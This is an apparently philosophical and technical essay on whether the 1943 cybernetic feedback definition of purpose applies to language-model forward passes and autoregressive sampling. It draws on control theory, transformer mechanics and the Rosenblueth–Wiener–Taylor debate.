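# The cybernetic feedback definition of purpose applied to forward passes and autoregressive sampling

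## Feedback, forward passes and autoregressive sampling

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, is one of the founding documents of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. Philosophers had long used the word "teleological" for whatever happens for the sake of an end. The paper narrowed it to behaviour controlled by negative feedback, which roughly means behaviour that depends on how far a thing still is from its goal. A torpedo that homes in on its target meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its movement has no particular final condition.

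Language models produce text by repeatedly running a computation that goes one way, from input to output. Can a one-way computation be purposive in the 1943 sense, and does feeding its outputs back in as inputs change the answer?

### A gun-aiming problem

In September 1940, during the German air raids on Britain, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener offered his services to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research. An anti-aircraft shell could take up to 20 seconds to reach an aeroplane, so a gunner who aimed directly at the aeroplane was sure to miss (Najafi and Galison, 2003, *The Ontology of the Enemy*). Wiener and Bigelow set out to build a predictor, a device that would track an aircraft and calculate where it would be when the shell arrived.

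The problem involved both a pilot and a gunner, so the two men needed a mathematical account of how people carry out movements. Wiener describes the one they reached in *Cybernetics*, the 1948 book that named the field. When someone picks up a pencil, signals from the eyes and muscles show how far the hand still has to go, and the movement proceeds so that this distance shrinks at each stage. The person does not command particular muscles. If that was right, too much feedback ought to produce a recognisable disorder, so they asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether there was a condition in which a patient reaches for something, overshoots and goes into an uncontrollable oscillation. Rosenblueth answered at once that there was, and that it was called purpose tremor. It often accompanies injury to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. The three then wrote the paper.

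According to Najafi and Galison, the predictor never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead. Feedback was also not new in engineering. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering cites steam-engine governors and household thermostats as earlier examples, and says the new step was extending the idea from such devices to animals and people.

### Open loops, closed loops and the sign of feedback

An open-loop controller acts without measuring the result during the action. A toaster on a timer, for example, heats for two minutes whether the bread is fresh or frozen. A closed-loop controller, such as a thermostat, measures the result and revises its action. The difference matters most when something unforeseen happens. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm grasping an object of unknown mass. The controller can detect the resulting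 error if it measures the arm's motion, but not if it relies only on a command computed beforehand.

Suppose a ship should sail due north, and an autopilot checks the compass once a minute. Four terms describe the arrangement:

- The *reference* is whatever fixes the goal state with which the present state is compared: here, the course set on the autopilot.
- The *error signal* varies with the difference between the present state and the goal state, and it alters the behaviour. Here it is the number of degrees by which the ship is off course.
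- The *gain*, written k, sets how strongly the controller responds. Each minute the autopilot turns the ship through k times the error.
- A *disturbance* is an outside change, such as a gust of wind, that pushes the ship away from its course.

Write r for the reference, y(t) for the heading at minute t, and e(t) = r − y(t) for the error. The autopilot's rule is y(t+1) = y(t) + k·e(t). Subtracting both sides from r gives

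e(t+1) = (1 − k)·e(t)

The error changes by a factor of 1 − k each minute, so after t minutes it is (1 − k)^t times its starting value. With a starting error of 8 degrees, three different gains produce quite different courses.

| Gain k | Factor 1 − k | Error, minute by minute | Course of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | Halves each minute |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 8, 12, 18, 27 | Grows on the same side |
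| 2.5 | −1.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27 | Swings from side to side, wider each time |

The error shrinks toward zero for any gain between 0 and 2. A gain of exactly 1 removes it in one step, and with a gain between 1 and 2, each correction overshoots by less than the one before. *Digital Control Example* (2004), an MIT course handout, shows the same progression in a control loop that also acts at fixed intervals, though its gain has a different scale. As the gain rises, the response changes from a slow approach to a single step, and then to an oscillation that dies out.

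In feedback, the effect of a system's output returns to its input. The feedback is negative if it reduces the deviation from a goal state and positive if it increases the deviation. The ship has negative feedback when k = 0.5 and positive feedback when k = −0.5. In the second case, a ship east of its course turns further east, as if its rudder were connected the wrong way round.

The loop with k = 2.5 is harder to classify. It was designed to correct errors, and it turns the ship towards north at every step, but it turns too far, and each larger error leads to a larger turn. Minute for minute, the errors are the same size as those of the ship with the reversed rudder and differ only in sign. Rosenblueth and his co-authors describe a light-seeking machine that fails in this way. It overshoots a moving lamp, receives a stronger stimulus to turn back, overshoots again, and finally misses. They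 compare it with a cerebellar patient whose hand shakes more and more as a glass of water nears the mouth. In their vocabulary, feedback with too little damping has *become* positive at certain frequencies of oscillation. Control engineers today would more often classify the loop by the direction of its correction and call it unstable negative feedback. *Physical AI* draws that distinction, and names delay as well as excessive gain among the causes of instability. The wording matters less than the fact that a device built to correct errors may enlarge them.

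A loop can also keep correcting without ever reaching its target. If a steady current adds 1 degree to the error each minute while k stays at 0.5, the error falls from 8 degrees to 5, 3.5, then 2.75, and eventually settles at 2, where each minute's correction offsets the drift.

### One forward pass

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often 100,000 entries or more. Most current models are transformers, a type of neural network. A *forward pass* is one run of the network from input through its layers to an output, with no path from the output back to the input. The input is the *prefix*, the text from which the model produces the next token. It consists of the user's prompt and whatever the model has already written.

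The network first replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. It also needs information about each token's position because, as *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) explains, the attention mechanism does not itself account for order. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, typically dozens. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their result to the vector they receive instead of replacing it, so the vector at each position is a running total of what all the layers so far have contributed. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

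Attention reaches only backwards. In the transformers that generate text, each position draws on itself and on earlier positions, a restriction that *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) calls masking. *Turbo Connection* (2026) writes the work of one layer as

h_l(i) = Block_l( h_(l−1)(i) ; h_(l−1)(0), …, h_(l−1)(i−1) )

where h_l(i) is the vector at position i after layer l. Everything on the right-hand side comes from the layer below. Information can move up the stack and forward along the text, and within a pass it can never move down. If a token's higher layers fed into its own lower layers, the computation would run in a circle, and the model would have to run its layers several times for a single token to resolve it, as the same paper notes.

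After the last layer, the network uses the vector at the last position to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then gives each token v the probability exp(o(v)) divided by the sum of exp(o(w)) over all tokens w, where o(v) is the logit of v. For the prefix "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". The forward pass outputs only these probabilities, not text.

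The number of layers limits how many operations one pass can perform in sequence. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, measured this on a small task in which the network is given the order of five objects and a series of shuffles and must name the final order. A two-layer transformer that answered in one pass solved series of up to six shuffles. At twelve or more shuffles it did no better than chance, even after eight times the standard training. A network of the same depth that passed its output at each position on to the next position solved every length in its training range, up to sixteen shuffles.

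### Autoregressive sampling

In *autoregressive sampling*, an ordinary computer program writes a text by running the forward pass repeatedly. The program uses the probabilities from each pass to choose one token, appends it to the prefix and runs the pass on the longer prefix. It stops when it chooses a special end marker or when the text reaches a set length. After "The capital of France is", it might choose "Paris", then run the pass on "The capital of France is Paris" and choose a full stop.

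Sloan (2026), in *Where is it like to be a language model?*, sets the program out in a few lines of code to make a point about where it sits. The loop is outside the forward pass, and a pass has no means of sensing whether it is running inside a loop at all. (The prefix may contain evidence of it, of course, for instance half an answer in the model's own style.) Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, put the loop into one formula:

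S(t+1) = S(t) ⊕ M(S(t))

S(t) is the token sequence at step t, M is the model together with the step that chooses a token, and ⊕ means "append". The output returns as input, but the formula contains no reference value r and no subtraction, so whether sampling is a control loop depends on whether the prompt or the model supplies them.

*Greedy decoding* always chooses the most probable token. Otherwise the program draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after dividing all the logits by a number called the *temperature*. At temperature 1, three candidate tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and at temperature 2 they are about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. The forward pass is the same in every case,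 because temperature is applied to its results. With random draws, the same prefix can lead to different texts, so Levy and colleagues count the random seed, the number that fixes the draws, as part of M's input.

The procedure as described would recompute every vector in the prefix for each new token. Programs avoid this with a *key-value cache*. At each layer, attention computes two vectors for every position, a key and a value. The key helps determine how much later positions draw on that position, and the value is the content they draw. A position never depends on anything after it, so its keys and values stay the same as the text grows, and the program can store them and process only the newest token. Sloan observes that without the cache, a model gives the same response more slowly.

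### What passes from one step to the next

The inventory for a standard transformer is short.

| Signal at step t | What becomes of it at step t+1 |
|---|---|
| The chosen token | Joins the prefix and enters at the bottom layer |
| Keys and values at each layer | Available to the same layer at later positions |
| The vector at the top layer | Dropped once it has yielded the logits |
| The probabilities, including those of tokens not chosen | Dropped once the program has chosen |
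| The network's weights | Unchanged throughout |

Levy and colleagues call the tokens the only carrier of information between steps, while Tirosh and colleagues count two channels, attention and the token. The two descriptions are compatible because, although a running system also passes keys and values between steps, the model could recompute all of them from the tokens, so they add no information. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person who must solve a problem on a whiteboard, loses all memory every ten seconds, and may add one word to the board each time.

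The two channels also run in different directions. Attention carries results only upwards, so a result that first appears at layer 20 is available at later positions only to layers above 20. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, call such results "depth-frozen" and add that the top layer's output never enters the cache. Results can return to the bottom of the stack only through the chosen token. With a vocabulary of 100,000, one token carries at most log₂(100,000) bits, or about 17, whereas the vector used to choose it holds thousands of numbers. If "Paris" is chosen, the same token goes back whether it led another word by 0.51 to 0.49 or by 0.99 to 0.01. Later steps might still reconstruct how close the choice was from the cached keys and values, but only in layers high enough to reach them.

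Some designs from 2026 feed back more than the chosen token. Wang and colleagues combine the token with the previous step's top-layer vector and feed the result into the bottom layer. Tirosh and colleagues feed back the more probable part of the model's output distribution, and *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) gives every layer access to deeper results from the previous position. The feedback in these models carries much more information than a word, so a conclusion about ordinary sampling need not hold for them.

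## What the 1943 definition requires

Rosenblueth and colleagues start from a method of study they call behaviouristic. The observer considers an object more or less apart from its surroundings and relates its output to its input. An input is any outside event that modifies the object, and an output is any change that the object produces in its surroundings. They contrast this method with a functional approach, which examines the object's parts and how they fit together.

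The method counts only the relation between an object's inputs and outputs as evidence. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, observes that this allows machines and animals to share a class, since their internal workings mostly differ. The method classifies two objects the same way if they respond identically to every input, however differently they work. A diagram of a transformer's layers is therefore relevant to the question of purpose only through what it implies about how outputs depend on inputs.

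### The classification

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines behaviour as any change of an object in relation to its surroundings. Because this covers nearly everything, the paper divides behaviour four times, each time pursuing one branch and leaving the other as what it calls an amorphous remainder.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first classifies behaviour by its source of energy. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for what it does, and passive otherwise. A thrown stone and a soaring bird both behave passively. The bird steers but takes its energy from the moving air, so passive behaviour can still involve control.

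Active behaviour is either purposeful or random. It is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" concedes that "may be interpreted" is vague, but defends the concept of purpose by pointing to voluntary action. A person who decides to drink from a glass selects the purpose, and the muscles follow. An experimenter who stimulates the motor regions of the brain activates only the output pathways, without any purpose. The paper gives this as the reason physiology had explained so little about voluntary movement. The argument is odd for a behaviouristic paper because it starts from what people are aware of when they act.

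The 1943 paper uses examples of machines to argue against the view that all machines are purposeful. Engineers design a roulette wheel so that its movement has no purpose. A clock's designer has a purpose, but the clock's movement has no final condition. A person can use a gun for a purpose or fire it at random, so reaching a target is not part of how the gun itself performs. In each case, the purpose of a maker or user is distinct from purpose in the machine's behaviour. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism does have purpose in its behaviour. Rózsahegyi (1969), in *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról*, a Hungarian study of the idea of an "inner goal" in cybernetics, compares the torpedo with the gun. A gun fires in the same way whether or not anything stands in front of it, so an explanation of the firing need not mention a target. The torpedo's whole operation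 changes when a target appears near it.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" further divides purposeful behaviour into feedback and non-feedback kinds. Engineers use "feedback" loosely for any arrangement that returns some of a machine's output energy as input, as in some electrical amplifiers, and strictly for behaviour controlled by the margin of error with respect to a goal. The classification uses only the strict sense. The paper describes feedback in the loose sense as positive, meaning that it adds to the input without correcting it.

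Output can return as input with either sign, so knowing that it returns is not enough to tell whether the feedback is positive or negative. Harold Black's amplifier used negative feedback. According to *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices, Black worked out at Bell Laboratories in 1927 how to stabilise undersea telephone amplifiers this way. He gave them far more amplification than they needed, then removed most of it by subtracting part of the output from the input. If the raw amplification is A and the returned fraction is β, the overall amplification is A / (1 + Aβ). With β at 0.01, an amplifier whose A is 10,000 multiplies a signal by about 99. When its vacuum tubes age and A drops to 5,000, it still multiplies the signal by about 98.

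The non-feedback class includes a machine set to run into a lamp although it cannot sense light, a snake striking at a frog, and a frog striking at a fly. The animals' strikes are so fast that a nerve impulse from the eye would probably arrive too late to alter them. The feedback class includes the light-following machine and the torpedo. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" considers feedback behaviour more effective, especially when the goal moves, despite the risk of growing oscillations. It finds the cerebellar patient's tremor so similar to the swings of a badly damped machine that it proposes a new hypothesis, that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

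Finally, feedback behaviour may or may not be predictive. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to without anticipating where the source will go. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. This is first-order prediction, because the cat extrapolates only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both target and stone, and using a sling or a bow requires a higher order still. An animal's senses can limit its ability to predict. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" argues that a bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because extrapolation needs a time axis and at least one spatial axis, whereas smell indicates only distance, through its intensity.

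"Predictive" thus applies only to behaviour that already has feedback, and it refers to predicting the future path of a goal. Predicting something else, as a language model predicts the next token, is not enough to place a system in the feedback branch. The stone-thrower belongs in that branch only if the act includes the aiming as well as the flight, because nothing about the target can change the stone's flight once it has left the hand, just as the fly cannot change the frog's strike.

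### Three readings

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides purposeful behaviour into a class with feedback and a class without it, then immediately states that "All purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back". If that is true, the second class should be empty, but the paper goes on to place the behaviour of a machine, a snake and a frog in it.

Nahas traces the trouble to the word "feedback". He proposes that a signal from the goal only starts the behaviour in the non-feedback class, while in the teleological class feedback adjusts the behaviour continuously. This fits the sentence after the troublesome one, which says that an object can reach a goal only if "some signals from the goal" direct it at some point. But it does not fit the strict definition of feedback a few lines earlier, which requires control by the margin of error. It also does not cover every member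 of the non-feedback class, since the frog sees the fly before it strikes, but the machine that cannot sense light never receives a signal from the lamp.

The text supports three different criteria:

- The *broad reading* comes from the definition of purposeful behaviour. It asks only that an observer can interpret the behaviour as directed to a final condition.
- The *middle reading* comes from the sentence about signals. Some signal from the goal must direct the behaviour at some time, possibly only before it starts.
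- The *strict reading* comes from the contrast with the non-feedback class, whose members receive no signals that modify their activity "in the course of the behavior". It asks that the error modify the behaviour while it is under way.

Suppose an act begins at time 0. Let u(t) be what the object does at time t, and e(t) its distance from the goal state. Under the strict reading, u(t) must depend on e(t), or on the error a moment earlier if signals take time to travel. Under the middle reading, the whole course of the act need only depend on e(0). The broad reading allows an act that depends on no error at all, as long as it leads to something recognisable as a goal. If a fly moves two centimetres to the side after the frog has begun its strike, e(t) changes but e(0) does not, and the strike lands two centimetres off.

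| Example | Broad reading | Middle reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roulette wheel, clock, ordinary gun | No | No | No |
| Machine set to hit a lamp it cannot sense | Yes | Only if the object includes whoever set it | No |
| Snake striking at a frog, frog striking at a fly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amoeba, pursuing cat, homing torpedo | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cerebellar patient carrying a glass | Yes | Yes | In part: the error alters the movement, but the swings grow |

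On the middle reading, a signal must direct the act and not just start it, since otherwise every device with a trigger would qualify. A mousetrap springs when a mouse touches it, but the bar follows the same path wherever the mouse is. The signal from the frog's eyes also directs its strike, because the position of the fly sets the direction.

On its last page, "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful reactions controlled by the difference between the object's state "at any time" and the final state, which is the strict reading. "Purposeful" keeps the broad reading. So something can be purposeful in the 1943 sense without being teleological, and a claim that a language model is "purposive according to cybernetics" might mean either. The strict reading is the more useful test, because the paper describes its own definition of purposeful behaviour as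 "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless" and says that the restriction to error control gives teleology its precision.

### The exchange with Richard Taylor

In October 1950 *Philosophy of Science*, which had published the original paper, printed a three-part argument about it. In the first part, *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor of Brown University objected to almost every definition in the paper. He noted that if behaviour is any change of an object relative to its surroundings, then a still object "behaves" whenever things move around it. The definition of a goal depends on the word "correlation", which appears once in the paper, without a definition. Taylor took it in its ordinary loose sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship.

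In so loose a sense, any process that stops has reached a goal. Rózsahegyi considers a wall clock that stops at eleven. Its hands have reached a final position at a definite time and place, but Rózsahegyi denies that this was the clock's goal, because the position does not help us understand how the clock ran beforehand. That seems right, but it adds to the 1943 definition a requirement that the final condition help explain the behaviour that leads to it. An observer who waits to see where a process ends and then calls that state its goal has not explained the behaviour. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

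In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor, who they said seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in their paper. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes their example of a car that follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They ask what important difference it makes to an analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being or mechanical sense organs and controls guide it. Nahas quotes the principle behind the question, that an observer must be able to recognise purpose from the nature of the act, without studying or speculating about the structure of the thing that acts.

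The example shows that an observer can detect control by error from outside. If the man crosses the road, the car crosses too, and if he doubles back, it turns round. A bystander can see these changes of course before learning who or what is steering. But the example stipulates the purpose at the start, so it does not show that the mechanism has a purpose in every sense in which a murderous driver has one. Taylor's worry was about how the bystander arrived at the stipulated purpose.

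According to Nahas, Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply also concedes that purposeful behaviour can be passive, and gives a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel as examples. The force that turns the needle is proportional to the sine of its angle from magnetic north, so it varies with the needle's deviation while the needle is moving, and the swings die down until the needle points north. The needle would therefore fit the wording of the strict reading as well as a torpedo does. The 1943 classification excludes it at the first division, between active and passive behaviour, because the needle does not supply its own energy. Anyone who drops that division needs another way to keep ordinary physical equilibria from counting as teleological.

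In his rejoinder, Taylor granted that the reply had made the position clearer and that he had been justly rebuked for offering no account of his own. He then gave one based on desire and belief. He used "belief" broadly enough to cover what nobody has consciously thought, so that a man whose chair collapses under him may be said to have believed that it would hold. On this view the two cars differ, because the human driver wants to hit the man and the steering mechanism presumably wants nothing. Further observation of the cars could not settle the dispute, which is about whether purpose is a pattern in behaviour or a state of an agent. According to Nahas, the philosopher Hans Jonas later made the related complaint that cybernetics confuses serving a purpose with carrying one out.

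*Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'* (Wimsatt, 1970) notes that the critics aimed mostly at the black-box method and the word "teleological", and that both sides accepted the notion of feedback more or less on intuition. For example, a footnote of Taylor's restates the 1943 definition by saying that negative feedback occurs when the effects of an object's behaviour act back on it to oppose whatever it is doing. Taylor presents this as the same idea, but it leaves out the goal. When a moving boat pushes water aside, the water's resistance opposes the boat's motion, but nothing compares the boat's position with a destination. The strict reading requires a deviation from some particular state, so opposition to change is not enough.

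### Goals that do not exist

The phrase "signals from the goal" raises another difficulty. The 1943 paper defines a goal as a final condition, which does not yet exist during the behaviour that leads to it, so it is unclear how it could send signals. The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised problems of this kind in a 1959 paper and again in a 1963 book, *The Anatomy of Inquiry*. As Rózsahegyi sets out the argument, only something that exists during the act can send signals, so the goal must be an object, such as the lamp, and the final state must be a relation to that object. Examples from the 1950 reply seem to support this. The goal of a sound-seeking torpedo is the source of the sound, the goal of a light-seeking machine is the light, and the goal of a mechanical dog chasing a rabbit is the rabbit.

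People also look for things that are not there. Nahas recounts a case that the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry described in 1918. Someone looking for a pin need not be responding to any particular pin, and can keep looking in a room that contains none, where no pin sends them signals. If the goal must be an existing object that emits signals, this search has no goal, although it is clearly purposeful behaviour. Perry compared the pin to a hypothetical key, which would fit a certain lock if the key existed.

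Treating the goal as an object is a problem even when the object is present. Rosenblueth and Wiener allow that one light-sensitive machine may seek light and another avoid it. Both receive the same signals from the same lamp. Rózsahegyi concludes that the goal is a relation between machine and lamp, and that the machine's internal structure gives the signals their meaning.

The best reply to Scheffler develops that thought. A reference has to exist during the behaviour, but it need not be the goal state or an object outside the system. For example, a thermostat may be set to 20 degrees in a new house that is at 14 degrees and has never been warmer. No room at 20 degrees exists to send the thermostat a signal. But its setting and its thermometer reading both exist now, and the 6-degree difference between them turns on the heating. Rózsahegyi's example of a ship's steering gear works in the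 same way. One voltage represents the helmsman's turn of the wheel and another the actual position of the rudder. A device subtracts one from the other, and the amplified difference drives a motor that moves the rudder. Yin, in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, extends the idea to living things, describing organisms as collections of negative-feedback systems that control what they perceive. The person looking for a pin compares an empty hand with a standard of success and keeps searching while the two differ.

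An internal reference also explains how behavior can be purposeful without the future acting on the past. Rosenblueth and his co-authors had insisted in 1943 that purpose, as they defined it, required no cause later than its effect. The 1990 essay *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* uses the search for misplaced car keys to argue that past experience guides such acts, and no future event does.

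This reply, however, requires a change to the 1943 wording, because the error signal no longer comes "from the goal" but from a comparison between the present state and the reference. It is also harder to reconcile with the behaviouristic method, since a reference inside the system is not among the outputs that an observer can see. Nahas describes a similar difficulty in the work of the psychologist Edward Tolman, who at first identified purpose with behaviour and, after criticism from a student, came to say that an observer infers it from behaviour. An observer can make this inference by experiment, pushing the system away from various states and seeing which of them it returns to. If someone opens the windows of the house on a cold day and the temperature falls and then climbs back to 20 degrees, they have good evidence of the setting without opening the thermostat.

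The reply does not explain where references come from. *The Things We Do* lists this among the questions that the cybernetic account left open, along with how a system represents its purpose. Rózsahegyi argues that nobody can explain why an automatic device has its goal without mentioning the people who built it, whereas Rosenblueth and Wiener thought the designers' aims irrelevant. Both positions are tenable because they answer different questions. A householder chose the thermostat's setting of 20 degrees, but the strict reading concerns only whether the thermostat corrects deviations from it.

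### A checklist for the strict reading

Behaviour must meet six conditions to count as teleological in the strict sense. The table applies them to the torpedo, which meets all six, and to the frog, which does not, although its strike is clearly aimed.

Two of the conditions prevent easy mistakes. The observer has to specify the goal state before knowing the outcome, or the stopped clock would count as purposeful. The observer also has to assess error reduction where the goal is within reach, or the search for a missing pin would fail the definition just because the pin isn't in the room.

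| Condition | What a judge has to establish | Homing torpedo | Frog striking at a fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | What is under judgement, and that it supplies the energy for its own behaviour | The torpedo with its motor and sensors | The frog |
| Output | The change that the object produces in relation to its surroundings | Its course through the water | The strike |
| Goal state | A particular final condition, specified independently of the outcome | Contact with the target | Contact with the fly |
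| Error signal | Something that varies with the difference between the present state and the goal state, and that reaches the object | Sound that varies with the target's direction | The sight of the fly, useful only before the strike |
| Change during the act | A different error produces a different movement after the act has begun | The torpedo turns when the target turns | The strike continues as aimed |
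| Reduction of the error | The change brings the object nearer to the goal state than it would otherwise have been | The torpedo closes on the target, unless it overcorrects | There is no correction to assess |

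## Choosing the object and the time span to be judged

The first item on the checklist is the object. Rosenblueth and colleagues define input and output relative to an object's surroundings, so both terms depend on where the object ends. A torpedo ends at its casing, but a language model has no obvious boundary. One observer may count a token as output while another counts it as a step inside the object. The two can agree on how the program works and still disagree about whether it involves feedback.

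Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that we must fix a system's boundary before we can decide whether it is an agent. They cite Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, where the stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. They also consider a learning program that processes its observations with a neural network. An observer could draw the boundary around the whole network and its random number generator, or around only the last few layers, and quantities such as the program's best rule for choosing actions can change depending on the boundary.

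*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of perspective rather than of the system. The objection seems weaker than it sounds, at least when applied to the choice of boundary. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but a radar gun can measure it once someone has chosen the frame. Likewise, once an observer has chosen the object's boundary, whether the object's output returns to it is a question of fact.

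### The network as the object

Suppose the object is the network, which a program runs once per token. Its input is the prefix and its output is a list of probabilities for the next token. The program that chooses a token and the growing text are then part of the surroundings, so each chosen token returns to the network from outside, as part of the next prefix.

Feedback can return to a system through its environment. When a torpedo guided by sound turns, it changes the direction, relative to itself, from which the target's sound arrives through the water, and its sensors register the difference. The text could similarly carry the effect of a network's output back to it as input.

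Whether the network has a return path depends on how long the observer watches it. A single forward pass has none, but during a 200-token reply, the same network receives the effects of its earlier outputs 199 times. So an observer who chooses the network as the object still has to specify a time span to settle whether there is a return path.

Sloan makes the narrowest choice, the single forward pass, because the rest of the sampling program is ordinary code with nothing mysterious in it. The essay considers the objection that a reply may be the real unit, just as the swarm, rather than a single bee, is the real organism. Sloan answers that a lone pass is useful in a way that a lone bee is not, since people would still consult a model that could reply with only one token. This is a good reason to judge a pass on its own, but it does not rule out judging larger objects as well. A thermometer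 reading is also useful on its own, and it still forms part of a thermostat's loop. Sloan is also asking where a model's experience would be, if it had any, and the best boundary for that question need not be the best one for purpose.

The 1943 definition also requires the object to supply its own energy, which a file of weights does not do. The object therefore has to be a running network together with its hardware and power supply.

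### The whole sampler as the object

The boundary can also enclose the network, the program that chooses tokens, and the text. Then only the prompt enters and only the reply leaves, and the path that returns chosen tokens to the network as input lies inside the object.

Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, writes autoregressive sampling in two ways. If the lengths of the prompt and reply are known and the random numbers are given, the whole process is one deterministic function from prompts to replies. It can also be written step by step, like the formula of Levy and colleagues, with each token depending on the tokens before it and on a random number. Only the step-by-step form shows the return path, because the single function shows just the prompt and the reply.

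An observer using a purely behaviouristic method, who sees only prompts and finished replies, could not distinguish the sampler from an enormous table that listed a reply for every prompt. But if the program accepts a prompt that ends mid-reply, the observer can start a second run from the original prompt followed by an altered piece of the reply. Because the tokens carry all the information from one step to the next, the second run continues just as the first would have after the same alteration.

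The main argument for judging the larger object is that many goals are achieved by whole replies. A correct proof or a working program usually takes many tokens, and a single list of probabilities is neither. Some research on what language models can compute draws the same boundary. For example, *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) assesses the whole process of appending tokens.

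Philosophers have also looked beyond the network when asking whom or what a user is talking to. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that the interlocutor is best understood as a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation, not as an abstract model or a piece of hardware. Keeling and Street (2026) discuss a complication raised by Jonathan Birch, that several models may take part in simulating one character within a single conversation. Birch concludes that no single mind lies behind the character. This complication matters less for a behaviouristic judgment of purpose, because the 1943 method ignores what an object is made of.

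### Longer time spans

If the time span is a whole conversation, new input arrives during the behaviour. In an example from *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026), a user asks for a flight to Boston on Tuesday, the model asks whether morning or afternoon would be better, and the user chooses the morning and requests a window seat. Nothing from outside guides the model while it writes its question, but the user's answer guides it later in the exchange. Park, de Polavieja and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* that coupling two systems creates a larger one, which may behave in ways that neither does alone. So if the user corrects the model's mistakes, the pair may have negative feedback even if the sampler by itself has none.

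Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, describes a language model as running on three clocks, which count layers, generated tokens and training steps. Farid calls training a closed loop in the control engineer's sense, because it adjusts the weights until the output reaches a goal. Someone who judges the system during training will therefore find an explicit measure of error and a procedure that reduces it. But the system making the corrections includes the training program, and the weights stay fixed while the model writes a reply. Feedback during training may explain why a model writes well, but it is not evidence of feedback while the model is writing.

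### The unrolling argument

Someone might object that no choice of object or time span can turn sampling into a loop. A recurrent network's activity feeds back into itself, but *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020) explains that any such network run for a finite time has a feedforward equivalent. This equivalent contains a copy of the network for each step, with every connection pointing forward. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) gives a formal version for a class of networks. If a network has n units and runs for T steps, a feedforward network of n(T + 1) units can do the same thing over those steps.

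Sampling can be unrolled just as easily. The first copy of the network takes the prompt as input, and token 1 is sampled from its output. The second copy takes the prompt and token 1, and token 2 is sampled from its output, and so on up to token T. The resulting graph is acyclic, meaning that no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. On this argument, sampling is just a longer one-way computation, and repeating a forward pass that lacks feedback cannot create feedback.

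The graph is accurate, but a thermostat's history also has an acyclic graph. The temperature at 9:00 determines whether the heating is on at 9:00, which affects the temperature at 9:01, which determines whether the heating is on at 9:01. Over an hour, the graph contains 60 temperatures and 60 heater settings, with no arrow pointing back in time. Acyclicity therefore doesn't rule out feedback, since thermostats and torpedoes both have it.

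Any such history can be unrolled into a sequence without cycles, because causes come before their effects. *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* (Reisach, Weichwald and colleagues, 2025) shows that a causal cycle between two variables requires at least one of them to cover more than one moment. An aspirin at noon may relieve a headache at one o'clock, and a headache at one may lead to another aspirin at two. The cycle appears only when "aspirin" stands for both tablets. Models of damaged materials also contain a loop, in which damage reduces stress and stress drives damage. *Physics-constrained differentiable causal discovery of constitutive mechanisms through boundary value problems* (2026) represents this in an acyclic graph by requiring every loop to pass through a time lag. The corresponding lag in autoregressive sampling is one token.

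The autopilot described earlier shows where feedback goes when its loop is unrolled. If a gust adds d(t) degrees to the error in minute t, the rule becomes e(t+1) = (1 − k)·e(t) + d(t), and after T minutes

e(T) = (1 − k)^T·e(0) + the sum over s from 0 to T − 1 of (1 − k)^(T−1−s)·d(s)

This is a one-way calculation from the starting error and the gusts to the final error, but its coefficients still contain the feedback. With k = 0.5, a gust that pushes the ship 8 degrees off course contributes 4 degrees to the error a minute later and 2 degrees the minute after that. With k = 0, the autopilot does nothing and all 8 degrees remain.

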